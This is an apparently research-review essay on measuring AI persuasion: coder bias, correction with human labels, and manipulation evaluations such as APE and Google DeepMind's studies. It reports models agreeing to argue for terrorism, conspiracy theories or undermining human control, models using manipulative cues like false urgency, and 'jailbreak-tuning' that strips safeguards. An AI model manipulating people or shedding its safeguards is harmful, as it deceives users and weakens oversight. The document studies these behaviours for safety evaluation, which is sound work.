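Two numbers describe a coder's errors on a yes-or-no label. Sensitivity is the share of truly favourable posts that the coder labels favourable (the same thing as recall), and specificity is the share of other posts that the coder correctly labels not favourable. Then:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

If the coder is equally accurate in both groups, subtracting one group's observed share from the other's gives

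observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, as in the earlier example of random mislabelling, the multiplier is 0.8, and a true difference of 10 percentage points becomes 8. Error rates that are the same in both groups cannot create a difference where none exists.

Unequal errors can. Suppose 40% of posts in both groups favour road pricing, but the coder recognises favourable posts more easily in the treatment group:

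| | Treatment group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| True share of favourable posts | 40% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Favourable posts labelled favourable | 38% of all posts | 34% of all posts |
| Other posts labelled favourable | 6% of all posts | 6% of all posts |
| Observed share of favourable posts | 44% | 40% |

With 2,000 posts in each group, this false effect of 4 points would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01), and collecting more posts would make it look more certain. A validation that mixed posts from both groups wouldn't reveal the problem, because the overall accuracy would be a respectable 90%.

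Scoring errors can also bias the estimated effect even when they average zero. If a coder scores posts in the treatment group 2 points too high and posts in the comparison group 2 points too low, the study overstates the effect by 4 points. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) sets out the algebra for simulated participants, and the same algebra applies to coding.

A partial check can miss such errors. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a model to label which jobs in LinkedIn advertisements were remote and then compared their pay with that of other jobs. The model tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs, so the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. The model's precision was good, but precision is calculated only from the jobs labelled remote, so it could not reveal the missed ones. Farahat corrected the estimate by having a sample of both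 the "remote" and "not remote" jobs checked blind.

### Whether AI-assisted prose causes unequal errors

Random assignment doesn't prevent unequal errors in a writing experiment, because the assistant changes the prose as well as the stance. The evidence that this matters for coders is indirect. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative on 0–100 scales. Writers who seemed least confident in their own words gained the most in perceived confidence (18.3 points at the tenth percentile). A coder could easily miss the stance of a hesitant, muddled paragraph but recognise it after an assistant had tidied the prose, as in the example with sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.95.

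This problem affects human coders as much as models, since the readers in that study were people. Some of the change is not coding error, because an assistant can actually make a paragraph's written stance more extreme.

A model might also be biased towards prose like its own. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that model judges tended to score text from their own developer's models higher, even under a neutral label. When the label named a rival developer's model, Claude rated texts higher and Gemini rated them lower. Researchers can prevent label effects by hiding the author and the condition, but they can't hide the style. However, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that model judges did not rate documents higher after an AI rewrite. Those judges were rating relevance to a search, so the result may tell us little about ratings of stance.

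Language models seem unlikely to mistake support for opposition when they code AI-written text. *IssueBench* (2025) compared 13 models with human labels for 500 AI-written responses on political issues, and the best model almost never confused a response in favour with one against. Most of its errors were between neighbouring labels, such as "only" and "mostly" in favour. Models may be less reliable at separating a mild stance from a neutral one. Abdulhai and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the essays on money and happiness, some of which GPT-4o mini had largely written. The rise in neutral essays among heavy users may well be real, but the result would look the same if GPT-4o had labelled essays neutral because their tone was balanced and impersonal. Only human labels for essays from each group could rule this out.

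### How the choice of model changes conclusions

Researchers who use an LLM coder have to choose a model, a prompt and settings, and these choices may affect their results. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for cases where these choices lead to a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not. They repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published datasets with 18 models and several prompts, producing 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where human labels did not, missed one that human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

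The strongest models gave wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These figures average the error rates for hypotheses with and without a true difference. By the same measure, random guessing that chose "no difference" half the time would be wrong 62.5% of the time. Missed effects were more common than false ones, as expected if most coding errors shrink differences. Better coding performance reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it, and high agreement among human coders did not predict a low risk.

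The error rate is less alarming than it sounds, partly because wrong conclusions were most common, at close to 70%, when the p-value was near 0.05. A result of p = 0.04 with human labels and p = 0.06 with model labels counts as a wrong conclusion, although the two estimates may be almost identical. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, where possible, and treated the remaining human labels as free of error. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The risk was lower for large effects, so an effect like the d = 0.5 on writing in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment is much less likely to produce a wrong conclusion than a shift of a few percentage points in how many people would share a post.

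Deliberate abuse is a more serious problem. By picking among the models and prompts, a dishonest researcher could have found a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had none, and reversed the direction of 68.3% of the true differences. Some of the models were very small, and an alert reviewer would question their use, but readers usually can't tell how many models a researcher tried. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choices in advance and report every combination they test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to using the next model released, which nobody can try out beforehand.

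### Correcting the estimate with human labels

The simplest fix is to have people code a random sample of texts from each group, without knowing the group or the model's labels, to check whether the model's errors are equal across groups. The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. The 150 difficult posts in the conspiracy study helped identify the models' weaknesses, but they can't correct the average on their own because their error rate isn't typical.

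Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a way to combine a few human labels with many machine ones. For an average, the estimate is

corrected average = model's average on the large set + average of (human label − model label) on the checked set

In the earlier example of a false effect, the model labels 2,000 posts in each group and finds 44% favourable in the treatment group and 40% in the comparison group. People and the model then both label another 200 random posts from each group. In the treatment group, the model labels 88 of the 200 favourable and people label 80 favourable, so the correction is (80 − 88)/200 = −4 points, which lowers the estimate from 44% to 40%. In the comparison group, both label 80 favourable, so the estimate stays at 40% and the false effect disappears.

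The correction makes the estimate less precise. The variance of each group's corrected average is roughly

variance of model labels / 2,000 + variance of (human label − model label) / 200

With the error rates in the example, the 95% interval for the effect is 0 ± 6.9 points. The 400 human labels alone would give ± 9.6, so adding the model's labels narrows the interval about as much as coding another 190 posts per group by hand. The model's labels alone would give ± 3.1, but around the wrong answer of 4. The second term shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, which narrows the interval. A bad model widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

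Random checking wastes some human effort on easy texts. Basic prediction-powered inference does not specify which texts people should code, as *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) notes. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) describes confidence-driven inference, in which people check more of the texts where the model reports low confidence. Researchers then have to adjust for having oversampled hard texts.

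Design-based supervised learning, developed by Naoki Egami and colleagues, makes this adjustment by giving every text a corrected label. If people didn't check a text, the model's label stands. If they did, the corrected label is

model label + (human label − model label) / probability of being checked

Suppose the model labels ten posts 1 (favourable) when the right label is 0, and each post has a one-in-ten chance of being checked by a person. If people check one of them, its corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9, which makes no sense for a single post. But the other nine keep the label 1, so the average of all ten is (9 − 9)/10 = 0, which is right. People might instead check none of the ten or several, but the average is right over repeated samples. The corrected labels can be used in a regression like ordinary ones.

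*Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that with only 25 human labels, the method's confidence intervals contained the true value more than 86% of the time in each of 17 tasks. That is good for so few labels, but below the usual 95%. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections of this kind reduced false positives to the expected rate but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. When they used 100 human labels alone, they got false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. A test with 100 labels also misses many real effects, so using human labels alone is attractive only if false positives are the main worry.

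All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Nakamura and colleagues object that some texts have no single correct label, and propose reporting a range. Suppose each group has 100 posts, of which 10 are ambiguous, and 45 posts in the treatment group and 35 in the comparison group are clearly favourable. The favourable share could be 45% to 55% in the treatment group and 35% to 45% in the comparison group, so the effect could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percentage points. The range reflects the ambiguity, but it is often too wide to be useful, which is a good reason to finalise the codebook before the experiment.

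### Testing whether a model can stand in for a person

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a direct test of whether a model can replace a human coder. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 texts:

1. Leave out one person and compare both that person's labels and the model's with the labels of the remaining people.
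2. Record the share of texts on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model.
3. Test whether the model's share is higher, after subtracting an allowance from the person's share because human labels cost more.
4. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests. If the model beats at least half of them, it passes.

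Suppose Ana, Ben and the model label a post favourable and Carl labels it unfavourable. When Carl is left out, the model matches both Ana and Ben while Carl matches neither, so the model wins. When Ana is left out, she and the model both match Ben but not Carl, and the tie counts as a win for both.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed the test with at least one prompt. A newer version of the test, *AltRA-Test* (2026), doesn't require the same people to label every text. Models passed it in about half of the setups. Whether they passed depended mainly on the task, and about 100 texts were often enough for the test.

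Passing the test justifies using the model in place of another coder of the same kind, but it doesn't show that the model's error rates are the same in the treatment and comparison groups. The coder with sensitivities of 0.95 and 0.85 is 90% accurate overall, so it could easily pass against people who are 85% accurate in both groups. It would still create a false effect of 4 points, which those people would not. A persuasion researcher can therefore leave most of the labelling to a model that passes, but still needs human labels for a random sample of perhaps a few hundred texts from each group.

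## What dangerous-capability evaluations of persuasion measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, so that its developer can decide which safeguards it needs and whether to release it. The developer therefore has to decide what to do if a chatbot moves attitudes by five points, while academic researchers can report the same result and leave readers to judge whether it matters.

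Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts. The misuse must also be reasonably capable of causing severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI.

Experiments can measure changes in belief and behaviour, but not severe harm, because researchers can't ethically cause it. Google DeepMind's experts therefore judge which routes to severe harm are realistic. Results from slider ratings and petition signing support a conclusion about danger only when combined with an argument about who might use the model, and on how many people.

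### Five outcomes

Evaluators count quite different things under the name of persuasion:

| Outcome | What evaluators count | Who receives the arguments | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Requests to persuade that the model accepts | A scripted user | Whether the arguments would work |
| Manipulative cues | Replies that use tactics such as false urgency | A real or simulated person | Whether the tactics work |
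| Simulated success | Simulated users who change position | Another model | Whether people would respond the same way |
| Self-reported change | Movement on a slider | A real person | Whether the person would act on it |
| Action | Signatures, gifts or purchases | A real person | Whether the person's opinion changed |

Attempts and cues measure propensity, which is how often a model tries to persuade or uses manipulative techniques. The other three measure efficacy, which is how much a model changes people.

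### Attempts to persuade

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), the best-known test of whether a model will try to persuade. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* introduced it in August 2025. Researchers instruct a model to persuade a user of a claim and record whether it tries. The topics range from "cake is better than pie" to recruitment for terrorism. Models that refused almost every direct request for help with a crime often agreed to persuade someone else to commit it.

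In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) ran APE on three models that have since been superseded. On plainly harmful topics such as torture and human trafficking, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade less than 10% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for the most cautious model in the 2025 test. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control.

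These rates depend heavily on the set-up. Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one. The setting made no difference to the other two models' low rates. The prompt also mattered somewhat. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 75% after the researchers deleted a sentence saying this was a research study and another urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it.

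Other testers got a much milder result for nearly the same model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), an outside group sent an earlier version about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. The two results needn't conflict, since APE's prompts instruct the model to persuade, while the outside group's may mostly have asked for something else. But either result alone would give a reader the wrong idea of how the model behaves.

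A model's willingness to attempt persuasion matters when people use the model as released. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it usually argued against them, and belief in them fell. A low attempt rate is less reassuring when someone can remove the safeguards. FAR.AI's researchers found that attackers could remove them through "jailbreak-tuning", further training designed to stop a model from refusing.

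Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ethically test whether arguments for terrorism work on real people. Google DeepMind's main manipulation study also left out such subjects, which the company tests separately, according to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). Evaluators therefore mostly know whether a model will attempt to persuade people on the most dangerous subjects, but their evidence about whether it would succeed comes from milder ones such as public policy and food supplements.

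### Manipulative cues and simulated people

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They treat it as harmful in itself, even if it doesn't change what the person believes or does, and call this process harm. Outcome harm occurs only if the person changes a belief or action to their own detriment. Counting manipulative cues measures process harm, but it is difficult to get a language model to recognise borderline cases.

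The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, using one of two prompts. In the explicit prompt, they also told the model to use particular manipulative cues, while in the non-explicit prompt they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. In conversations with real people about policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue under the explicit prompt and 8.8% under the non-explicit one. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on an out-group.

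When the model talked to simulated participants, played by another language model, the rates more than doubled, to 64.5% and 22.3%. When its task was simply to help the simulated user reach a decision, only 1.9% of its replies contained a cue. The 8.8% in the human study, where the model was also pursuing a hidden goal, is therefore a poor estimate of how often it manipulates people unprompted.

Akbulut and colleagues think the rates were higher because simulated people behave differently in conversation. That is likely, but the researchers could also prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would read the replies, so the prompts may account for part of the increase.

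Simulated people's responses are an even less reliable measure of success. Akbulut and colleagues wrote four characters, combining high or low expertise with high or low resistance. The prompt for one of the less resistant characters gave it "a tendency to accept its advice", meaning the model's, while more resistant characters tended to challenge the model. The researchers used the characters only to count cues. Measuring how far the characters changed their minds would largely have measured the effect of the researchers' own instructions.

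A simulated person without such instructions could still be too easy or too hard to persuade. That wouldn't matter much for comparing models if their order of persuasiveness were the same with simulated people as with real people. To find out, evaluators would have to test a good number of models on both.

### Nine studies with real people

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. They randomly assigned about a third of participants to each prompt and a third to a comparison group that read one-sided cards. Chatbot conversations lasted at least five turns. Everyone rated their position from 0 to 100 before and after, and then had two chances to act:

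| Domain | Belief | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Support for a policy | Sign an anonymous petition | Give part of a £3 bonus to a civic non-profit |
| Finance | Division of an imaginary £1,000 between a safe and a risky fund | Talk to a professional adviser | Stake an extra £1 on the chosen strategy |
| Health | Preference between two supplements | Consult a health adviser | Give up part of the bonus for a trial of the chosen supplement |

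The amounts are for British participants. The researchers had invented the non-profits, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

They turned the ratings into two yes-or-no measures. People who began on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards could "flip" by crossing 50. Everyone else could "strengthen" by moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. As in the mock vote on basic income, a flip depends only on crossing the line, regardless of how far someone moves. A supporter who went from 60 to 79 would miss the threshold for strengthening by a point, while one who went from 96 to 98 would meet it. These rules make results easy to report as odds ratios but discard most of the information about how far people moved.

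### Which measures moved

Each cell gives the odds ratios relative to the cards, first for the explicit prompt and then for the non-explicit one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

| Measure | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Flipped belief | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
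| Commitment in principle | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In the policy domain, the chatbot changed both measures of belief and increased petition signing. The paper's text lists "flipped behaviour" among the significant policy results, but its appendix shows that the measure was flipped belief. In finance, the chatbot changed beliefs and raised the share of people who staked money, but had no clear effect on whether people sought advice. In health, the explicit prompt flipped more people's beliefs than the cards did, and the non-explicit prompt strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did. Neither prompt clearly changed what people did.

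The health results are too imprecise to establish that beliefs changed without a change in behaviour. For the explicit prompt, the 95% interval for buying a supplement trial runs from 0.87 to 1.53, which includes the effect on flipped beliefs (1.42). The gap between belief and behaviour is much clearer in finance, where the interval for flipped beliefs starts at 2.63 and the interval for seeking advice ends at 1.49.

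Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation by AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. That is true relative to the cards, but the cards themselves worked much better in some domains than in others:

| Share of eligible people whose belief strengthened | Cards | Chatbot with explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17% | 49% |
| Policy | 47% | 56% |
| Health | 58% | 59% |

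The chatbot strengthened beliefs only slightly more often in health than in finance, but the odds ratios differ greatly because the finance cards had so little effect. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the cards could explain part of the difference. They presented the health cards as reviews from focus groups, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' views on the finance cards. The proportions of people whose beliefs strengthened aren't strictly comparable either, because moving imaginary money between funds is a different task from choosing a sleeping tablet.

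Comparing a chatbot with leaflets that a manipulator could already print is a sensible way to measure what the chatbot adds, but the result depends on how persuasive the leaflets are. If the cards in the health study had been less persuasive, the same model would have appeared more dangerous.

Safeguards may also have held down the health results. On a five-point scale, people who talked to the non-explicit chatbot rated its knowledge at 2.78 in health and 4.32 in policy, and they found it more repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about medical subjects may have kept it close to the information in its prompt. If so, the study measured the model's ability as limited by its safeguards, and someone who removed them might get a larger effect.

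The researchers also report large differences between countries. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they made both kinds of commitment more often in policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. However, these tests pooled the conditions, so they compare how often people in each country signed, gave or changed their minds. Indian participants might sign more petitions whether or not a chatbot has talked to them. To show that the chatbot influenced one country more than another, the researchers would have to compare its advantage over the cards in one country with its advantage in the other. Testing models where people will use them is sensible, but this comparison doesn't show that it is necessary.

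### What the commitments record

In the policy study, the petition always supported the side the participant had just chosen on the slider, and a signature counted only if the chatbot or cards had argued for that side. To be counted, a participant therefore had to end up on the side argued for and then sign, so the signing measure partly depends on the belief measure.

We can roughly estimate how much this matters from the published counts if we assume that everyone who began neutral or on the promoted side also finished there.

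1. With the non-explicit chatbot, 684 people began there and 232 others flipped, so 916 of 1,192 (77%) finished on the chatbot's side.
2. With the cards, 666 began there and 174 others flipped, so 840 people (69%) finished on the cards' side. Of these, 409 signed, which is 48.7%.
3. If the 916 people in the chatbot group had signed at that same rate, 37.4% of the whole group would have signed.

The actual signing rates were 38.8% with the chatbot and 33.6% with the cards. Changes in belief alone could account for 3.8 points of this 5.2-point rise, even if the chatbot made nobody on its side more willing to sign. The true share may be lower, because people who have just changed sides are probably less willing to sign than long-standing supporters.

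These results aren't independent evidence that beliefs and actions move together, because the petition people were offered depended on their slider ratings. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the petition didn't depend on ratings, and effects on attitudes and signing hardly correlated across conditions. Google DeepMind could remove the dependence by offering everyone the petition for the side being promoted, regardless of their rating.

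The finance and health commitments have a different weakness. As Akbulut and colleagues describe these tasks, people staked money on whichever strategy they had chosen and paid for a trial of whichever supplement they preferred, so someone who rejected the chatbot's recommendation could apparently still count as having made a commitment. The share who staked money rose from 52% with the cards to 62% with the explicit prompt, but some of those people may just have felt more confident about their own plan after discussing it.

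Staking the extra £1 was also a fairly good bet. It could double, stay the same or halve, so it would be worth £1.17 on average if the three outcomes were equally likely. A rise in requests for professional advice is even harder to interpret. It would show that the chatbot had influenced people, but it might well leave them safer, since a good adviser might talk them out of a choice the chatbot had manipulated them into.

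### More cues without clearly larger effects

The chatbot's replies on policy were more than three times as likely to contain a manipulative cue under the explicit prompt, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the prompts. Across all three domains, 3 of the 12 outcomes differed significantly, and all three measured changes in belief. The explicit prompt strengthened more beliefs in finance, and it both strengthened and flipped more beliefs in health. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether the explicit prompt also produced more cues in finance and health.

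This is good evidence that counting cues is a poor substitute for measuring effects, but weak evidence that manipulation doesn't work. In the explicit group, 40.3% of people signed the petition, about 1.5 percentage points more than in the non-explicit group. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.4 to 5.5 points. The non-explicit chatbot's advantage over the cards was 5.2 points, so the explicit prompt might have added nothing or doubled the effect.

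The ratio between the groups was probably also smaller than the single-reply figures suggest. If each of five replies had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a cue, 37% of conversations would contain at least one, compared with 84% if the chance were 30.3%. The second figure is a little over twice the first, although the ratio would be higher if cues tended to cluster in the same conversations.

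People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model wanted in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The researchers did not assign these cues at random, so the cues may not have caused the differences. For example, a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. The researchers also tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe this analysis as exploratory.

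Honest arguments also change beliefs, so a change in someone's beliefs doesn't show that the chatbot manipulated them. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. Only the comparison between the two prompts can separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary persuasion, and the separation is imperfect because the chatbot also used some manipulative cues under the non-explicit prompt.

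### How developers and regulators use these tests

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The company sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level to give it early warning. If a model crosses that threshold, the company assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If a model reaches the critical level, the company recommends stronger protection against theft, and it may release the model only after an internal body has accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The critical level for manipulation is still exploratory. An update in April 2026 added lower warning levels for some other risks but not for manipulation.

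Google DeepMind first applied this policy to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, with a smaller British study of 610 people. It based its decision mainly on efficacy, because the critical level concerns what a model can do when someone misuses it. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not come near the alert threshold.

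Kowal and colleagues object that the odds of flipping people's beliefs more than doubled between the two models, and that the study was too small to tell whether this increase was real. They think Gemini 3 Pro was most likely more effective as well as more willing. They are right that the study was too small. Even if 421 people (everyone assigned to a chatbot) had talked to each model, and half had started on the opposite side, the study would have had only an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.7 between the models. Finding "no significant uplift" is therefore compatible with a substantial improvement. But the estimated increase is so imprecise that it is only weak evidence of one, and Kowal and colleagues cite only the two belief measures, not the petition or the donation.

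Google DeepMind has kept testing for manipulation since then, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on it, including a section on testing by independent groups. King writes that the company also plans to study audio, video, images and models that can take actions, and is looking for ethical ways to test persuasion on deeply held beliefs.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent policy. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures concern how models respond to requests and how customers use them, so they don't require an estimate of how persuasive a model is.

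The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, requires signatories to assess four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation under the Code covers the distortion of beliefs or behaviour, whereas Google DeepMind's critical level requires a model to change both. A chatbot that changed many people's opinions without affecting what they did could therefore be a concern under the Code but fall short of Google DeepMind's level.

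The EU's AI Act uses a different test, banning subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. Akbulut and colleagues argue that a definition based only on outcomes doesn't suit testing before release, when evaluators can reliably observe the model's behaviour but not its later effects on the public. They hoped cues might predict those effects, which would let developers screen models without recruiting thousands of people. Their results give little support to that hope, so developers still have to test a model on people to learn how far it changes them.

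## What the disagreement means for safety thresholds

Once a developer has tested a model on people, it has to turn the results into a decision about safeguards. The usual reasoning has three premises:

1. The harm to prevent is a change in what many people believe and do.
2. The test measures how far one conversation moves people's attitudes.
3. Models that move attitudes further in the test could do more harm.

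If all three hold, the developer can draw a line on the attitude scale and treat any model above it as dangerous.

Beliefs and actions can change separately, although the description of the harm assumes they change together. Chatbots have led more people to sign petitions while hardly changing support, and language models have altered the stance of posts without the writers knowing. In the last experiment by Costello and colleagues, promoting conspiracy theories raised belief but changed little in what people would post. A developer that treats belief, action and public writing as one harm can't say which of them its threshold covers.

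The test measures attitudes reasonably well, but usually only just after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert persuaders, most of the effect they found had faded five to ten months later, so a high score may reflect a mostly temporary change. Demand effects could also push a harmless model over a fixed threshold, even if they didn't change how models rank. Some developers haven't measured attitude change at all. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) criticises OpenAI for basing its o1 model's "medium risk" rating for political persuasion mainly on raters' judgments that its messages were persuasive.

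Disagreement about how models rank is the most serious problem, because a threshold is useful only if the models above it are more dangerous than those below. In the petition experiments, effects on attitudes had almost no correlation with effects on signing, though a moderate one remains possible. Most of the comparisons were also between prompts, not between models, which are what developers compare. A more capable model may do better on every measure, as AI did against the canvassers, so the experiments don't support the third premise, but they don't refute it either. Disagreement about the size of effects is easier to deal with. If the effect on one measure were always twice the effect on another, a developer could adjust the threshold to match.

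### Two models and three rules

Suppose a developer sets its safety thresholds at a 10-point change on a 0–100 attitude slider and a 15-percentage-point change in petition signing, both compared with a neutral chat. It tests two hypothetical models, Larch and Rowan. Larch argues with facts, and moves attitudes by 13 points and signing by 9 percentage points. Rowan gets people to make plans and promises, and moves attitudes by 7 points and signing by 21 percentage points. The difference between the models is exaggerated, but the pattern resembles the one in the March petition experiment.

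| The model needs safeguards if | Larch | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Any measure is over its line | Yes | Yes |
| All measures are over their lines | No | No |
| The average is over the line, with effects as shares of each line | No (0.95) | Yes (1.05) |
| The average is over the line, with effects in standard deviations | Yes (0.415) | No (0.385) |

Averaging effects requires a common scale, and two defensible scales can pick out different models from the same data. Dividing each effect by its threshold gives Larch 13/10 = 1.30 on the slider and 9/15 = 0.60 on signing, an average of 0.95, which is just under 1. The developer could instead divide each effect by the standard deviation of its outcome, say 20 points for the slider and 50 percentage points for signing. Larch then scores 0.65 and 0.18, an average of 0.415. The thresholds convert to 0.50 and 0.30, an average of 0.40, so Larch is now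 over and Rowan is under.

Existing policies also differ on which changes count. Google DeepMind's critical level requires changes in both beliefs and behaviour, while the EU's Code of Practice covers changes in either.

### False alarms and misses

Acting when any one measure shows an effect catches models that are dangerous in only one way, but it also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a model has no real effect on any of 12 outcomes, the number Google DeepMind reported for each prompt, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The real figure would be lower because outcomes from the same people are correlated. Google DeepMind also corrected for the number of tests, which reduces false alarms.

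Hackenburg and colleagues faced the same problem when they checked whether any individual human had out-persuaded AI. With 318 estimates, about 16 would have looked significantly better by chance even if every persuader had been exactly as good as AI. Only three did, and the researchers rightly did not claim that those three people could out-persuade AI.

Requiring every measure to cross its threshold produces misses instead. If a model truly exceeds the threshold on four outcomes and a study has an 80% chance of detecting each, the study will detect all four only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time, assuming independence. Larger samples would raise that percentage, but they wouldn't help identify Larch or Rowan under this rule, because each is below one of the thresholds.

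Averaging reduces noise when the outcomes measure the same thing, but the petition results put that in doubt. Averaging can also make a model look less dangerous when some outcomes are irrelevant. If the developer added a third outcome that Rowan didn't affect at all, Rowan's average would fall from 1.05 to 0.70, even though it would collect as many signatures as before.

In early-warning testing, a false alarm leads to another test, while a miss may lead to the release of a dangerous model. A sensible compromise is to treat a threshold crossing on any measure as a warning, then retest only the outcomes that crossed, using new participants. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, an outcome with no real effect has a 0.05² = 0.25% chance of crossing both times. Across 12 such outcomes, if they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 46% to 3%. However, a real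 effect with an 80% chance of detection in each test would pass both only 64% of the time, so the second sample should be larger.

### Measures for four threats

| Threat | Closest practical measure | Weakness of an attitude score taken after one chat |
|---|---|---|
| Swaying votes | Intended vote, asked again weeks later | Much of the change fades before polling day |
| Mobilising people who already agree | Signing, attending or giving, among supporters | Supporters' attitudes have little room to rise |
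| Getting one employee to take a harmful step | Share of people who break a rule in a realistic exercise | An average hides rare successes |
| Slowly shifting what people write | Posts over several weeks, scored by coders who don't know who had the assistant | Authors' attitudes may barely change |

Attitude questions are a better stand-in for votes than for most other actions, because someone who is going to vote anyway gives up nothing extra by choosing a different candidate. Petitions are a worse stand-in for votes, because most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause and would probably have voted for the campaign anyway.

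The test should also use the same channel as the threat. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American campaigns experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. In an experiment with champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI, which usually wrote 294 words almost instantly, to replies of about 55 words at human writing speed. It became 4.2 points less persuasive and did no better than the debaters, whom the researchers had coached. A score from long, fast replies could therefore overstate how persuasive the same model would be by text message.

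A petition is a fair test of whether a model can mobilise people to take other small actions, but a poor test of whether it can mobilise them to do things that take a whole day, risk arrest or hurt someone. If people act when their willingness passes a threshold, a model that brings many people just over a low threshold may bring nobody over a high one. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the actions in their petition experiments as relatively undemanding and want tests of more consequential ones, such as vaccination. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, similarly objects that people in the Save the Children experiment gave away only fractions of a pound. They had also just received that pound as a bonus, so giving it up was not much like donating from their savings.

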